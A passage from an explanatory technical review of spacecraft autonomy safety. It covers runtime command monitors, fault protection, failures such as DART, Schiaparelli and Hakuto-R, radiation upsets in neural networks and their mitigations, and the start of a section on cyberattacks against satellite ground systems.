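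The paper's main evidence is one worked example. A satellite's AI submits a request to analyse images for wildfires three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. The solar panels produce 4.20 watts and the satellite already uses 3.70. The analysis would use another 0.52, leaving a shortfall of 0.02 watts, but the rule requires a surplus of 0.5. The monitor flags the request and postpones the analysis by six minutes, to what Barma and colleagues call the sunlit period after the eclipse.

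The example contains a mistake, because six minutes later the satellite would be three minutes into the shadow. An eclipse in the example's orbit lasts roughly half an hour, so the postponed analysis would run entirely on the battery. The battery rule might not stop the analysis, because it only checks that the charge is above 20% at that moment. An implicit monitor that projected the charge to the end of the eclipse would be a better test.

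Barma and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to simulation. They state that two verification tools confirmed the seven properties, but they do not present the tools' output, and they leave timing measurements to another paper. They prove that checking time grows in proportion to the number of rules, but the proof covers only the final comparisons, not work such as calculating how a manoeuvre would change the collision risk. Checking commands before execution is sensible, and CAPSTONE's Safety Check did something similar near the Moon. But no test results show how many dangerous or harmless commands Glass Box would stop.

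### Thresholds, counters and spares

Most fault protection starts with a threshold. For example, the software switches off some equipment if a battery's voltage falls below a set value. A single low reading may only be noise or the effect of a radiation particle on the electronics, so the software usually waits for several in a row. It counts them with a persistence counter, which resets to zero after a good reading.

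Suppose a sensor reports once a second and noise pushes one reading in a thousand past the threshold. If the software reacted to each one, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day. If it waited for three of these readings in a row, and the errors were independent, it would raise one about every 32 years. The improvement is usually smaller because noise often comes in bursts, for example from a loose connector. Waiting also delays the response to real faults, and a counter that needs five readings could by itself account for the five-second delay in the docking example.

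False alarms can be dangerous. If a serious fault occurs once in ten years and the monitor raises one false alarm a year, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Operators may then raise the alarm threshold or disable the monitor. An unnecessary shutdown during an engine burn can also cause harm.

Many faults require spare hardware as well as a monitor to detect them. If two identical sensors disagree, the software can tell that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. With three, it can use majority voting to identify the faulty one. Another method compares each reading with a model of how the hardware should behave. A 2025 poster from JPL describes a simulated attitude-control system that diagnoses faults this way. Its software then checks whether enough working parts remain to control the spacecraft and reduces the mission's activities if necessary. Stottler Henke's *Dis-MAESTRO*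 describes a related trial on real hardware. For 18 months from February 2022, the company's software detected and diagnosed faults in the power system of a small satellite kept aboard the International Space Station.

Fault responses usually escalate. If a gyroscope stops reporting, the software might first repeat its request, then restart the gyroscope, then switch to a spare. Trying the mildest remedy first makes sense because many faults are temporary, and a restart is much less disruptive than losing a unit for good. The layers of fault protection need to coordinate, because if the main computer switches to the spare while a lower-level program is still restarting the original, both units may end up off.

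The last resort is safe mode, a minimal state that keeps a spacecraft powered, thermally safe and able to communicate while it waits for help. The spacecraft typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun, shuts down its instruments and contacts the ground. It still has to find the Sun and control its orientation in safe mode, so it needs some working sensors and actuators.

NASA's Parker Solar Probe is an extreme case because it flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere while out of contact with Earth. *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019), from the laboratory that built the probe, describes its fault management as highly autonomous. The probe can stop its science observations, but near the Sun it must keep its heat shield pointed the right way at every moment, even in safe mode.

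### When a spacecraft cannot stop

Safe mode relies on the spacecraft being able to wait for instructions, which is usually possible in orbit but not during arrival at a planet. If fault protection had shut down Juno's engine during the arrival burn and waited for instructions, the probe would have flown past Jupiter before a reply could arrive. Juno therefore had a rule for restarting the engine.

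Before a spacecraft fires its engine to enter orbit around a planet, engineers reconfigure its fault protection. They turn off responses that would interrupt the manoeuvre and keep those that help to complete it, such as switching quickly to a spare computer. A warning that would trigger safe mode during the cruise may be worth ignoring for half an hour, because damage to an individual part would be less serious than failing to reach orbit.

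A spacecraft has even fewer options during landing. If a lander one kilometre above the Moon came to a halt and shut down its engine, it would hit the ground 35 seconds later at about 57 metres per second. It could hover only until its propellant ran out. Early in the descent, a lunar lander with enough propellant can climb back to orbit, but below some altitude its only safe option is to land. A Mars lander under a parachute cannot return to orbit at all.

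The case for runtime assurance is weaker in landing than in docking, where a simple backup can brake and retreat. During the last part of a landing, the backup has to land the vehicle, so it may be nearly as complicated as the controller it replaces. If it uses the same state estimate, it may also make the same error.

### Designing the protection from a model

Engineers often add fault protection after designing the rest of the spacecraft, and the work may be done by a separate team that keeps its own records. The two teams can then disagree about how the spacecraft is put together. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, updated in August 2026, describes an attempt to avoid this on HelioSwarm, a mission of nine satellites that will study turbulence in the solar wind.

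Qualtech Systems modeled HelioSwarm's hub and its eight smaller satellites in SysML v2, a standard language for describing engineering designs. Its software converted this design model into a model of possible failures, which it used to produce a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree analysis. A failure modes and effects analysis describes what would happen if each part failed. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as losing contact with a satellite, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The software also recommended design changes, including where to place sensors.

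If the design changes, engineers can regenerate the analyses from the new model instead of correcting them by hand, which should prevent many inconsistencies. NASA used early design information for the demonstration and ran nothing on a spacecraft, so the demonstration is evidence about a design method, not about protection in flight. NASA also doesn't report how the results compared with a manual analysis. Like a hand-drawn fault tree, an automatically generated one can omit a danger if the design information is incomplete. For example, if nobody has recorded that two functions use the same sensor, the tree will treat them as independent.

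### DART's collision avoidance

A hidden dependence of this kind contributed to a collision in orbit in 2005. DART, a NASA spacecraft unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name, was supposed to approach an old satellite called MUBLCOM without human help. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART's designers gave it no way to receive commands because they wanted to demonstrate full autonomy. Ground staff saw it using too much propellant but could not intervene.

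The trouble began with an error of about 0.6 m/s in the velocity measured by DART's satellite-navigation receiver. Uncorrected, this error would shift the estimated position by 108 metres in three minutes. Whenever the estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the receiver's data, which included the wrong velocity. The estimate then drifted again, and the cycle repeated about every three minutes throughout the mission.

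Engineers had known about the receiver's error, but nobody had installed the correction. The simulator used in testing assumed perfect velocity measurements, so it could not reveal the problem. The team had also changed a setting late in development without testing the change properly. The new setting made the software rely too heavily on its own estimate, and NASA found that the original setting would have broken the cycle.

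DART carried a laser-based sensor that could accurately measure the distance to the MUBLCOM satellite, but the software would use those distances only after the spacecraft had passed through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than 2 metres. The sensor continued to supply accurate directions without distances, so DART stayed aimed at MUBLCOM while its software had no accurate distance to it.

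The spacecraft also had a collision-avoidance function, but it relied on the same faulty navigation data. It activated 83 seconds before the impact and could not take effective action. When DART struck MUBLCOM at 1.5 m/s, its navigation system estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 m/s. Those values would easily have satisfied the test *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. Improving the formula could not have helped, but an independent distance measurement might have.

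Both spacecraft survived the collision, but less than four minutes later DART's fault protection ended the mission because the software wrongly calculated that the propellant was almost gone. About 30% was left. NASA concluded that the remaining propellant would have allowed only a few more minutes of operation, not enough to complete the mission's objectives.

### Two landers and two opposite errors

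Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) explains that the lander began to rotate unexpectedly fast when its parachute opened. The rotation exceeded the range of the lander's inertial measurement unit, which measures turning. Lakdawalla (2016) quotes ESA's earlier statement that this lasted about one second, longer than expected.

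A one-second error can have a lasting effect because software finds orientation by adding up measured rotation. If the assumed rate is wrong by 100 degrees per second for one second, the calculated orientation will be wrong by 100 degrees until something corrects it. Schiaparelli's software needed the orientation to convert the slanting distance measured by its radar into a height:

height = distance × cos(angle from vertical).

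If the radar measures 4 kilometres at an angle of 60 degrees from vertical, the lander is 2 kilometres up. If the software takes the angle to be 120 degrees, the cosine is negative, and the software calculates from the same correct measurement that the lander is 2 kilometres below the ground.

After calculating that the lander was underground, the software released the parachute early, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for use after landing. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and ESA estimates that it hit the ground at 540 km/h.

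The software had compared the radar data with its own estimate before using them. After the comparison had failed for more than five seconds, the software accepted the radar data anyway, because the lander could not land without them. That rule was defensible, since the lander could not stop and wait, and the radar was working. The mistake was to check only the radar data and not the estimated orientation. Schiaparelli carried only one inertial unit, according to *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018), so the software could not check that unit's readings against a second one. But it could still have rejected a negative height, because a lander descending on its parachute must be above the ground.

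In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, on Hakuto-R Mission 1, through almost the opposite error. As the lander flew over the rim of a crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. ispace (2023) reports that the software classified the new readings as abnormal because they differed too much from its own altitude estimate, and rejected them from then on. The company had added this filter to protect the lander against a faulty sensor, but Mehta points out in *Moon Monday #129* that the sensor was right.

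Such a filter can make an error persist. If it rejects a correct reading, the estimate stays uncorrected, so the next correct reading also differs from it and is rejected too. According to ispace, Hakuto-R slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued down slowly until its propellant ran out, then fell. A fall from 5 kilometres in lunar gravity ends at about 130 m/s.

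Digital Trends reports that the team had changed the landing site and had not sufficiently considered the terrain along the new route. Simulations of the original route could not show how the filter would react to this crater rim. Maps from lunar orbiters already showed the crater, so simulating the new route with realistic terrain would probably have exposed the problem.

Schiaparelli's software accepted good radar data but combined them with a bad orientation, while Hakuto-R's software rejected good altitude data and kept a bad estimate. It is not safe for software always to trust either the sensor or the estimate. One improvement is to reject an isolated strange reading but re-examine the estimate if many later readings agree with each other. However, a sensor stuck at one value also gives consistent readings, so the software needs further evidence, such as a terrain map, a second type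 of sensor or physical limits on how quickly altitude can change.

### Shared causes

Duplicate parts help much less if one event can disable them all. Suppose each of two sensors has a 1% chance of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If the sensors also share a power supply that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, almost all of it from the supply. A third sensor on the same supply would lower the risk of losing them all only to about 10 in 10,000.

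Software faults are a particularly common shared cause of failure because identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Grosvenor and colleagues point to nuclear plants, where such faults have been the main concern about shared causes and the usual defence is to use different designs. This defence is imperfect. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same difficult inputs. Different designs also fail together if they receive the same wrong data, as DART's guidance and collision avoidance did.

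ECSS advises against using one learned component to compensate for another. Two networks trained in the same simulator may both make errors on terrain that the simulator left out. Even if their training data differ, engineers would have to show that the second network works in the situations where the first fails, which are usually the ones with the least data. Using a network to check its own output, as Glass Box partly does, is an even weaker safeguard, because the network's confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs.

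Hobbs and colleagues' watchdog is open to the same objection, because they fitted it to simulations of the network it monitors. It may still be useful for warning operators or switching to a simpler controller early. But the final limit should come from something that does not depend on the training data, such as a braking formula that uses distances from a separate sensor.

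## Radiation faults in processors and neural networks

A single energetic particle can change the numbers a processor is using, even when it is running a simple braking formula. Most of these errors disappear without doing harm. Some stop the computer, which fault protection can usually detect. The most dangerous errors for autonomous software leave the computer running at normal speed but producing wrong answers.

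### What radiation does to a chip

Spacecraft encounter cosmic rays from outside the solar system, energetic particles from solar eruptions, and belts of particles trapped by a planet's magnetic field. Move the Needle's *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026) distinguishes cumulative radiation damage from the effects of individual particles. Four effects matter most to software.

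| Effect | Cause | Result | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ionising dose | Many particles over months or years | Trapped charge in insulating layers gradually changes how transistors behave | Shielding, or a more tolerant chip |
| Single-event upset | One particle | A stored bit changes, but the hardware is undamaged | Rewrite the correct value |
| Functional interrupt | One particle | A program or the whole computer stops working | Restart, reboot or power cycle |
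| Latch-up | One particle | A path opens for a large current, which can burn out the chip | Cut the power quickly |

Engineers measure dose in rads, and one rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. Dose adds up fairly predictably, so engineers can expose a chip to several times the expected total and see whether it still works. Upsets are random and can begin on the first day of a mission. A chip that survives a very large dose may still have frequent upsets. Shielding helps more against dose than against upsets, because the most energetic cosmic rays pass through any practical thickness of metal.

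### From one particle to a wrong command

Suppose a cosmic ray hits the memory of a satellite whose neural network controls its reaction wheels. As the particle crosses the silicon, it frees one electron for about every 3.6 electronvolts of energy it loses. If it loses 100,000 electronvolts near one memory cell, it frees about 28,000 electrons, with a charge of about 4.5 femtocoulombs. Some modern cells change state if they collect as little as one femtocoulomb. The error can then spread in four steps:

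1. The cell collects the charge and flips from 0 to 1.
2. The processor reads the number containing that bit, which is one of the network's weights.
3. The network multiplies an input by the wrong weight, and the error passes through the later layers to the output.
4. The flight software sends the resulting torque command to a wheel, and the satellite turns too fast.

The error can disappear at any step. The charge may be too small to flip the cell, or the program may overwrite the cell before reading it. If a weight is corrupted but its input is zero, the product is still zero. A ReLU neuron turns every negative sum into zero, so an error that makes a negative sum more negative has no effect. An image classifier may still give the correct class the highest score. Engineers call these effects masking. A monitor may also reject an excessive torque command before it reaches the wheel.

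An error's duration matters as much as its size. A particle that disturbs one calculation might spoil one command, and a satellite hardly moves in the second before the next command. If a particle corrupts a neural network weight, the wrong value stays in memory and affects every later command until it is replaced.

### One bit in a weight

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a number *E*, and 23 fraction bits that form a number *F*. For ordinary values,

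value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + *F*/2²³).

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of those eight bits flips, *E* becomes 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping other bits changes the value much less.

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
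| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Most trained weights are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes almost any of them enormous. Only one bit in 32 has this effect, which helps explain why networks often seem robust when researchers flip bits at random. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) summarizes earlier radiation studies as showing that networks may tolerate some bit errors but fail sharply when a fault hits a critical weight, an intermediate value or the control logic.

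The effect of a bit flip also depends on the network's design. ReLU passes a huge positive sum on to the next layer, whereas a function that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, limits it to 1. Storing weights as 8-bit integers prevents a flip from producing a huge weight. If the integers from −128 to 127 represent weights between −1 and almost 1, the worst flip changes a weight by 1, for example from 0.5 to −0.5. Checking that each weight lies within its expected range would easily catch a weight of 10³⁸, but not this change.

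### Neural networks in a proton beam

Researchers measure how often such errors occur by putting running computers in front of a particle accelerator. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, tested a small commercial board running Linux. They had built a neural network accelerator in the programmable logic of the board's main chip, which is circuitry that engineers can rewire by loading new data. The neural network accelerator ran ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on ten photographs in blocks of 100 classifications. Neither the network nor the board had any special protection against radiation.

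The work stopped seven times. Two of these stoppages required only a program restart, four required a reboot or reset, and one ended only after the team turned off the beam and cycled the power. In two other cases, the computer kept working but gave wrong answers. Of the 6,200 classifications the team recorded, 42 were wrong.

Of those 42 errors, 39 came in a row within one block of 100 pictures. The network classified the first 61 correctly, then labelled every remaining picture a bird, although none of the ten photographs used in the test showed one. Answers continued to arrive every 23 or 24 milliseconds, Linux reported no error, and the memory test before the block had found nothing wrong. The run of errors ended only because the test procedure reloaded the accelerator after each block. The next block failed to run, so the reload may not have cleared the underlying fault.

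All nine failures began under a wide beam that covered the processor, the memory chip and nearby parts of the board, and none began under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. That suggests the other parts are vulnerable, but the wide-beam runs came later, when the board had absorbed more radiation. The team lost many of the records from the higher-energy runs, where both silent errors occurred, so there may have been other silent errors. Its check recorded only the class the network ranked highest, so it would have missed any error that didn't change that class.

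Google tested a much larger chip, its Trillium TPU, which it designed for data centres on Earth. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes flying such chips on satellites in low orbit. It estimates that they would receive a dose of 150 rads a year behind about a centimetre of aluminium shielding.

| | Commercial board | Google TPU |
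|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 image classifier | Transformer, the type used in language models |
| Proton energy | 20 to 58 MeV | 67 MeV, less after passing through other parts |
| Silent wrong results | 2 events, covering 42 answers | One event per 14 to 20 rads |
| Detected failures | 7 interruptions | One uncorrectable memory error per 44 rads, one crash per 5,000 rads |
| Silent share of events | 22% | About 70% |

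The last figure for the TPU is only approximate because it combines rates from separate tests. The shares probably differ because the wide beam on the small board hit parts that keep Linux running, while Google aimed its beam at the TPU and tested the host computer separately.

At 17 rads per event, one TPU in that orbit would have about nine silent errors a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues convert this to roughly one failure per three million answers, assuming one answer a second, and consider that rate probably acceptable. The conversion also assumes that each event spoils only one answer. Google's test program stopped at the first significant error, so it could not measure how long an error would have lasted. A fault like the one Memon and colleagues recorded would spoil every answer until the network was reloaded, which could mean tens of thousands of answers if operators reloaded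 it once a day.

The small board appears to fail less often. Its cross-section for interruptions, which is the number of interruptions divided by the number of protons per square centimetre, was 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres under the wide beam. Google's conversion of dose to protons gives about 1.2 billion protons per square centimetre a year in its proposed orbit. Multiplying the two suggests about one interruption every two years. This estimate is very rough because protons in orbit have a wide range of energies, small satellites often have thinner shielding, and neither beam contained the heavy ions found in cosmic rays.

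A thousand TPUs would together have about one silent error an hour. These errors are a bigger problem for training than for inference, because a wrong number can enter the weights and affect everything the network learns afterwards. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave that effect for further study.

### Tracing errors inside the chip

Beam tests show how often a system fails but rarely which circuit was responsible, and they are slow. The experiment in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) took more than 27 hours of neutron beam time to process 360,000 small images on a chip running a spiking network, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) argues that beam testing alone may not give designers enough information to decide what to protect.

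Fault injection fills some of this gap. Engineers simulate the chip, change a chosen signal at a chosen moment and observe the effects. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) did this for a network that filters data from Belle II, a particle-physics detector on Earth. They injected 1,442,840 upsets across 211,245 signals, about seven per signal, and ranked the stages of the circuit by how urgently they needed protection. They looked for deadlocks, timeouts and damaged data packets, so the study provides little evidence about wrong answers that arrive on time.

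A simulation's results also depend on which faults its designers inject. Many studies flip one bit in a weight, as in the example of 0.5. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million simulator hours of faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor. When those faults corrupted bits in a result, they usually corrupted more than one. Other faults turned a result into zero, infinity or a "not a number" code. Flipping single bits is a fair model of many memory upsets, but apparently a poor one for faults in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

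### Correcting memory before a second error

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each piece of data. In the simplest Hamming code, four data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

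If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 6, the position of the error, so the memory flips that bit back.

This code can't correct two errors at once. If bits 3 and 5 both flip, checks 2 and 4 fail again, and the memory wrongly flips the bit at position 6. Practical memories therefore add another check bit that detects double errors but can't correct them. A common arrangement uses eight check bits for every 64 data bits.

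Error correction can give the processor the right data without rewriting the faulty word in memory. This happened in the processor's internal memory on the board that Memon and colleagues tested, where Linux reported an error at the same address in nine blocks. A second upset in that word would have made it uncorrectable. Spacecraft therefore use scrubbing, in which a program or circuit regularly reads the whole memory and writes corrected values back. Configuration data for programmable logic also need scrubbing, because an upset there can change the circuit.

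A rough calculation shows why the interval matters. If upsets strike *N* words at random at a total rate *r*, the expected number of words hit twice within a time *T* is about

(*rT*)² / 2*N*.

*Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's space-weather centre, SIDC, cites an expert estimate that memory at airliner altitudes might suffer around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte during a solar storm in November 2025. A gigabyte holds 125 million 64-bit words. If a gigabyte of satellite memory had that error rate constantly, about 1,100 words would have double errors after a year without scrubbing. With hourly scrubbing, a double error would occur about once in eight years.

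That assumes every upset hits a single bit. But one particle can flip several neighbouring cells at once, before scrubbing can correct any of them. Designers therefore place the bits of each word far apart on the chip, so that a cluster of flipped cells causes one correctable error in each of several words.

### Watchdogs, known answers and lockstep

A watchdog is a timer that restarts the computer unless a program resets it regularly. It works well if the program freezes. It would not have reacted to the 39 false birds, because the program kept running at its normal pace.

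Memon and colleagues conclude that such systems need checks on the content of their answers. One option is to occasionally give the network a picture with a known answer. A photograph of a dog would have exposed the bird fault at once, since every picture produced the same answer. Subtler faults might affect only some inputs, so a few test pictures could miss them. The computer can also calculate a checksum of the stored weights and compare it with the original, which reveals a changed weight but not a fault in the accelerator's circuits.

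In lockstep, two processor cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. A mismatch doesn't show which core is wrong, so the system usually stops and restarts. Lockstep also doesn't protect data that the cores share. If both read the same corrupted weight, they will compute the same wrong torque and their outputs will match.

### Two votes out of three

With three computers and a majority vote, the system can continue through a fault instead of stopping. Let *R* be the probability that one computer works correctly throughout a given period. If failures are independent and the voter is perfect, the system works in two cases. All three computers work, with probability *R*³, or exactly two do, with probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*), because any one of the three may be the one that fails. The total is

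*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

For *R* = 0.99 this gives 0.9997. The chance of failure falls from 1% to about 0.03%, more than 30 times lower.

Voting improves reliability only if *R* is above 0.5. At *R* = 0.5 the formula also gives 0.5, and below that three computers are less reliable than one. A long mission can reach this point if failed computers are not restored. With a constant failure rate and no repairs, a system of three voting computers lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single computer, because it fails as soon as two of the three have failed. The system therefore has to restart the outvoted computer and copy correct data into it after each disagreement.

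The other assumptions can matter even more. The table shows the effect of adding one weakness at a time to the trio with *R* = 0.99, using invented but plausible probabilities.

| Added weakness | Chance that the trio fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| The voter fails once in 1,000 periods | 0.13% |
| One particle corrupts two copies once in 1,000 periods | 0.13% |
| All three computers meet the same software bug once in 200 periods | 0.53% |

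If the voter is only as reliable as each computer, the three-computer system is slightly less reliable than a single computer, so some designs triplicate the voter as well. Storing the copies far apart keeps a single particle from corrupting more than one. Identical software is harder to deal with, because three computers with the same bug will produce the same wrong answer and the voter will accept it. Voting can also protect a neural network from radiation faults, but it can't correct errors the network learned in training. If a network misjudges a patch of sand, all three copies will make the same mistake.

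Programmers can also store redundant copies of individual values. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how Daniels's team kept three copies of all critical data in the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, one of them with every bit inverted. If a fault set all three locations to zero, the inverted copy would no longer be the inverse of the other two, so the software could detect the fault.

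### Hardened processors and ordinary chips

Radiation-hardened processors use circuits and manufacturing methods that reduce these effects at the source, but they are slow and expensive. Tech Times' *NASA's New Radiation-Hardened Chip* (2026) reports that the best-known model, the RAD750, came out in 2001 and runs at no more than 200 megahertz. More than 150 have gone into space, including those that run the James Webb Space Telescope and Perseverance. The RAD750's slowness is why Perseverance's planner does not backtrack.

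NASA and the manufacturer Microchip are developing a replacement under the High Performance Spaceflight Computing project, with a goal of up to 100 times the capacity of current space computers. NASA's *Hello Universe* reports that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory began radiation, heat and shock tests and simulated landings based on real missions in February 2026. It also reports early indications that the chip has 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use. According to Tech Times, the chip had not yet qualified for flight in May, and no mission had committed to being the first to use it.

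The gain for a given program may be much smaller. The new chip has several cores, and a planner that places one activity at a time can't easily divide its work between them. Microchip rates the chip for a total dose of 100,000 rads and has tested it to 200,000, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026). That is ample for most orbits, but engineers can't tell from a dose rating how often upsets will occur.

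Commercial chips are faster and cheaper than radiation-hardened ones, and some tolerate more radiation than their makers intended. The memory in Google's TPU began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, well above the 750 rads Google expects it to receive over five years in orbit. Other tests on a single chip still passed at doses up to 15,000 rads.

Ingenuity, the helicopter that NASA flew on Mars, is the usual precedent for using commercial processors. It processed navigation images on a Snapdragon 801, a phone processor, and ran its flight controls on automotive microcontrollers with lockstep cores. NASA had planned up to five flights, and the helicopter made 72 between 2021 and 2024. This is good evidence that a phone chip can survive for years on Mars, but weaker evidence about radiation-induced upsets in flight, because the helicopter spent only about two hours in the air and its computer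 could restart safely on the ground.

Other missions have started with tasks where errors do little harm. ESA's PhiSat-1 satellite, launched in 2020, used a commercial vision chip to discard cloudy pictures, so an error could lose at most a photograph. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor designed for data centres.

A spacecraft can run the neural network on a fast commercial processor, and the monitor and backup controller on a slower radiation-hardened one. The monitor can then catch bad commands caused by bit flips as well as by poor training, unless it relies on data that only the commercial chip has processed, such as a position calculated from camera images.

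### The Airbus recall

Radiation may have caused a serious incident even at airliner altitudes, where it is weaker than in space. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly pitched down. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet of altitude, according to the preliminary report of the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries.

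Four weeks later, Airbus announced that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix because "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the wings and tail. The problem affected one version of that computer running software called L104, according to Airbus's notice to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Airlines had to return to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warned that an uncommanded movement could put more load on the aircraft's structure than it can withstand.

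The evidence for a particle strike is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except an upset. SIDC adds that no burst of solar protons was in progress that day, so a cosmic ray is a more plausible cause than the Sun. A strong solar storm arrived on 11 November, when airliners were still using L104, but SIDC mentions no further incidents during it. The FAA's directive refers only to a malfunction. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Airbus's early assessment identified the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. The NTSB's investigation was still open in the spring of 2026.

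A similar event in 2008 gives reason for caution about blaming radiation. A Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty unit had sent spikes of wrong data, and in rare circumstances the flight-control software responded to them by lowering the nose. Investigators judged it extremely unlikely that a particle strike was the cause.

The cause has not been confirmed, but if Airbus is right about the upset, the same A320 hardware was acceptably safe with one version of the software and unsafe with the next. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and whose critical data had no spare copies, though he calls this a guess. If so, the aircraft's redundant computers did not protect the new function. A software update to a spacecraft could also add an unprotected function, so engineers should repeat the fault-injection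 tests after each update, even if the hardware has not changed.

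## Protection against hijacking and hostile data

Radiation flips bits at random, but an attacker can choose which ones to change and when. Much of the evidence engineers collect about accidental faults is therefore weaker when applied to attacks. Thousands of random runs without a failure suggest failures are rare, but an attacker who finds one input that triggers a failure can use it every time.

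Attackers also have more than one way in, because a spacecraft takes commands, software and measurements from many other systems.

| Route | What an attacker could gain | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ground systems | The operators' own ability to send valid commands | Logins, separate networks, a second person's approval for dangerous commands |
| Command link | Control from another antenna | Authentication and replay protection |
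| Onboard software | More control than the command set allows | Security testing, separation of functions |
| Suppliers | A hidden foothold before launch | Inspection, limited access for each component |
| Sensors | Influence over the spacecraft's own decisions | Independent measurements, physical limits |
| Software and model updates | Lasting control, or altered behaviour | Signatures, secure boot, checks on training data |

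Suppliers matter most for small satellites. *SpyChain* (2025) notes that these satellites rely heavily on third-party hardware and often use the core Flight System (cFS), a NASA software framework that lets teams add components as needed. A malicious component could behave properly during integration tests and later send false telemetry in the correct format. Inspection may miss such a component, so engineers should also restrict each component to the messages it needs to send.

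### Attacks through the ground

The best-known attack on a satellite service happened on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that an intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the network that managed customers' modems and sent the modems legitimate management commands. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory and took tens of thousands of modems across Europe offline. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* records that several governments blamed Russia, which denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

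Viasat found no evidence that the intruder had compromised the satellite, but the attack shows how little link security helps once an intruder is inside the operator's network, because the commands then come from the operator's own systems. A spacecraft control centre has the same weakness. One partial remedy is to require a second person, using a separate login, to approve commands that could do lasting damage.

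*NASA Software AIT-GUI Allowed Spacecraft Commands Without any Login* describes a flaw disclosed in August 2026 in a browser-based console for an open-source toolkit from JPL. Anyone who could reach the console over a network could issue commands without logging in. A firewall was not enough protection, because an operator who visited a malicious website could unknowingly pass on an attacker's request. The developers released a corrected version, but The Hacker News examined its code and found that the console still gave a valid session to anyone who requested one. Neither of the two published advisories names a mission that uses the console, and there is no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

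A related flaw affected the same toolkit's interface to the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to contact distant probes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-60113*, someone without a password could inject data into active spacecraft links. This is less serious if the spacecraft authenticates its commands and the keys are kept elsewhere, because the spacecraft would reject injected commands. A hijacked console is more dangerous because the control centre may add valid authentication to whatever the console sends.

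*Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing* (Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues, 2025) listed 34 flaws, nine of them rated critical, in seven widely used packages for mission control and flight software. About two-thirds have catalogue numbers from 2023 or 2024, so the presentation partly collected earlier findings. The group also demonstrated attacks, including one that used a rogue ground station to run code on a spacecraft with cFS. N2K reported that this attack was simulated. A flaw in a package does not prove that any particular satellite is open to attack, because the mission may have extra protection around the package.

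### How a spacecraft recognises its operators

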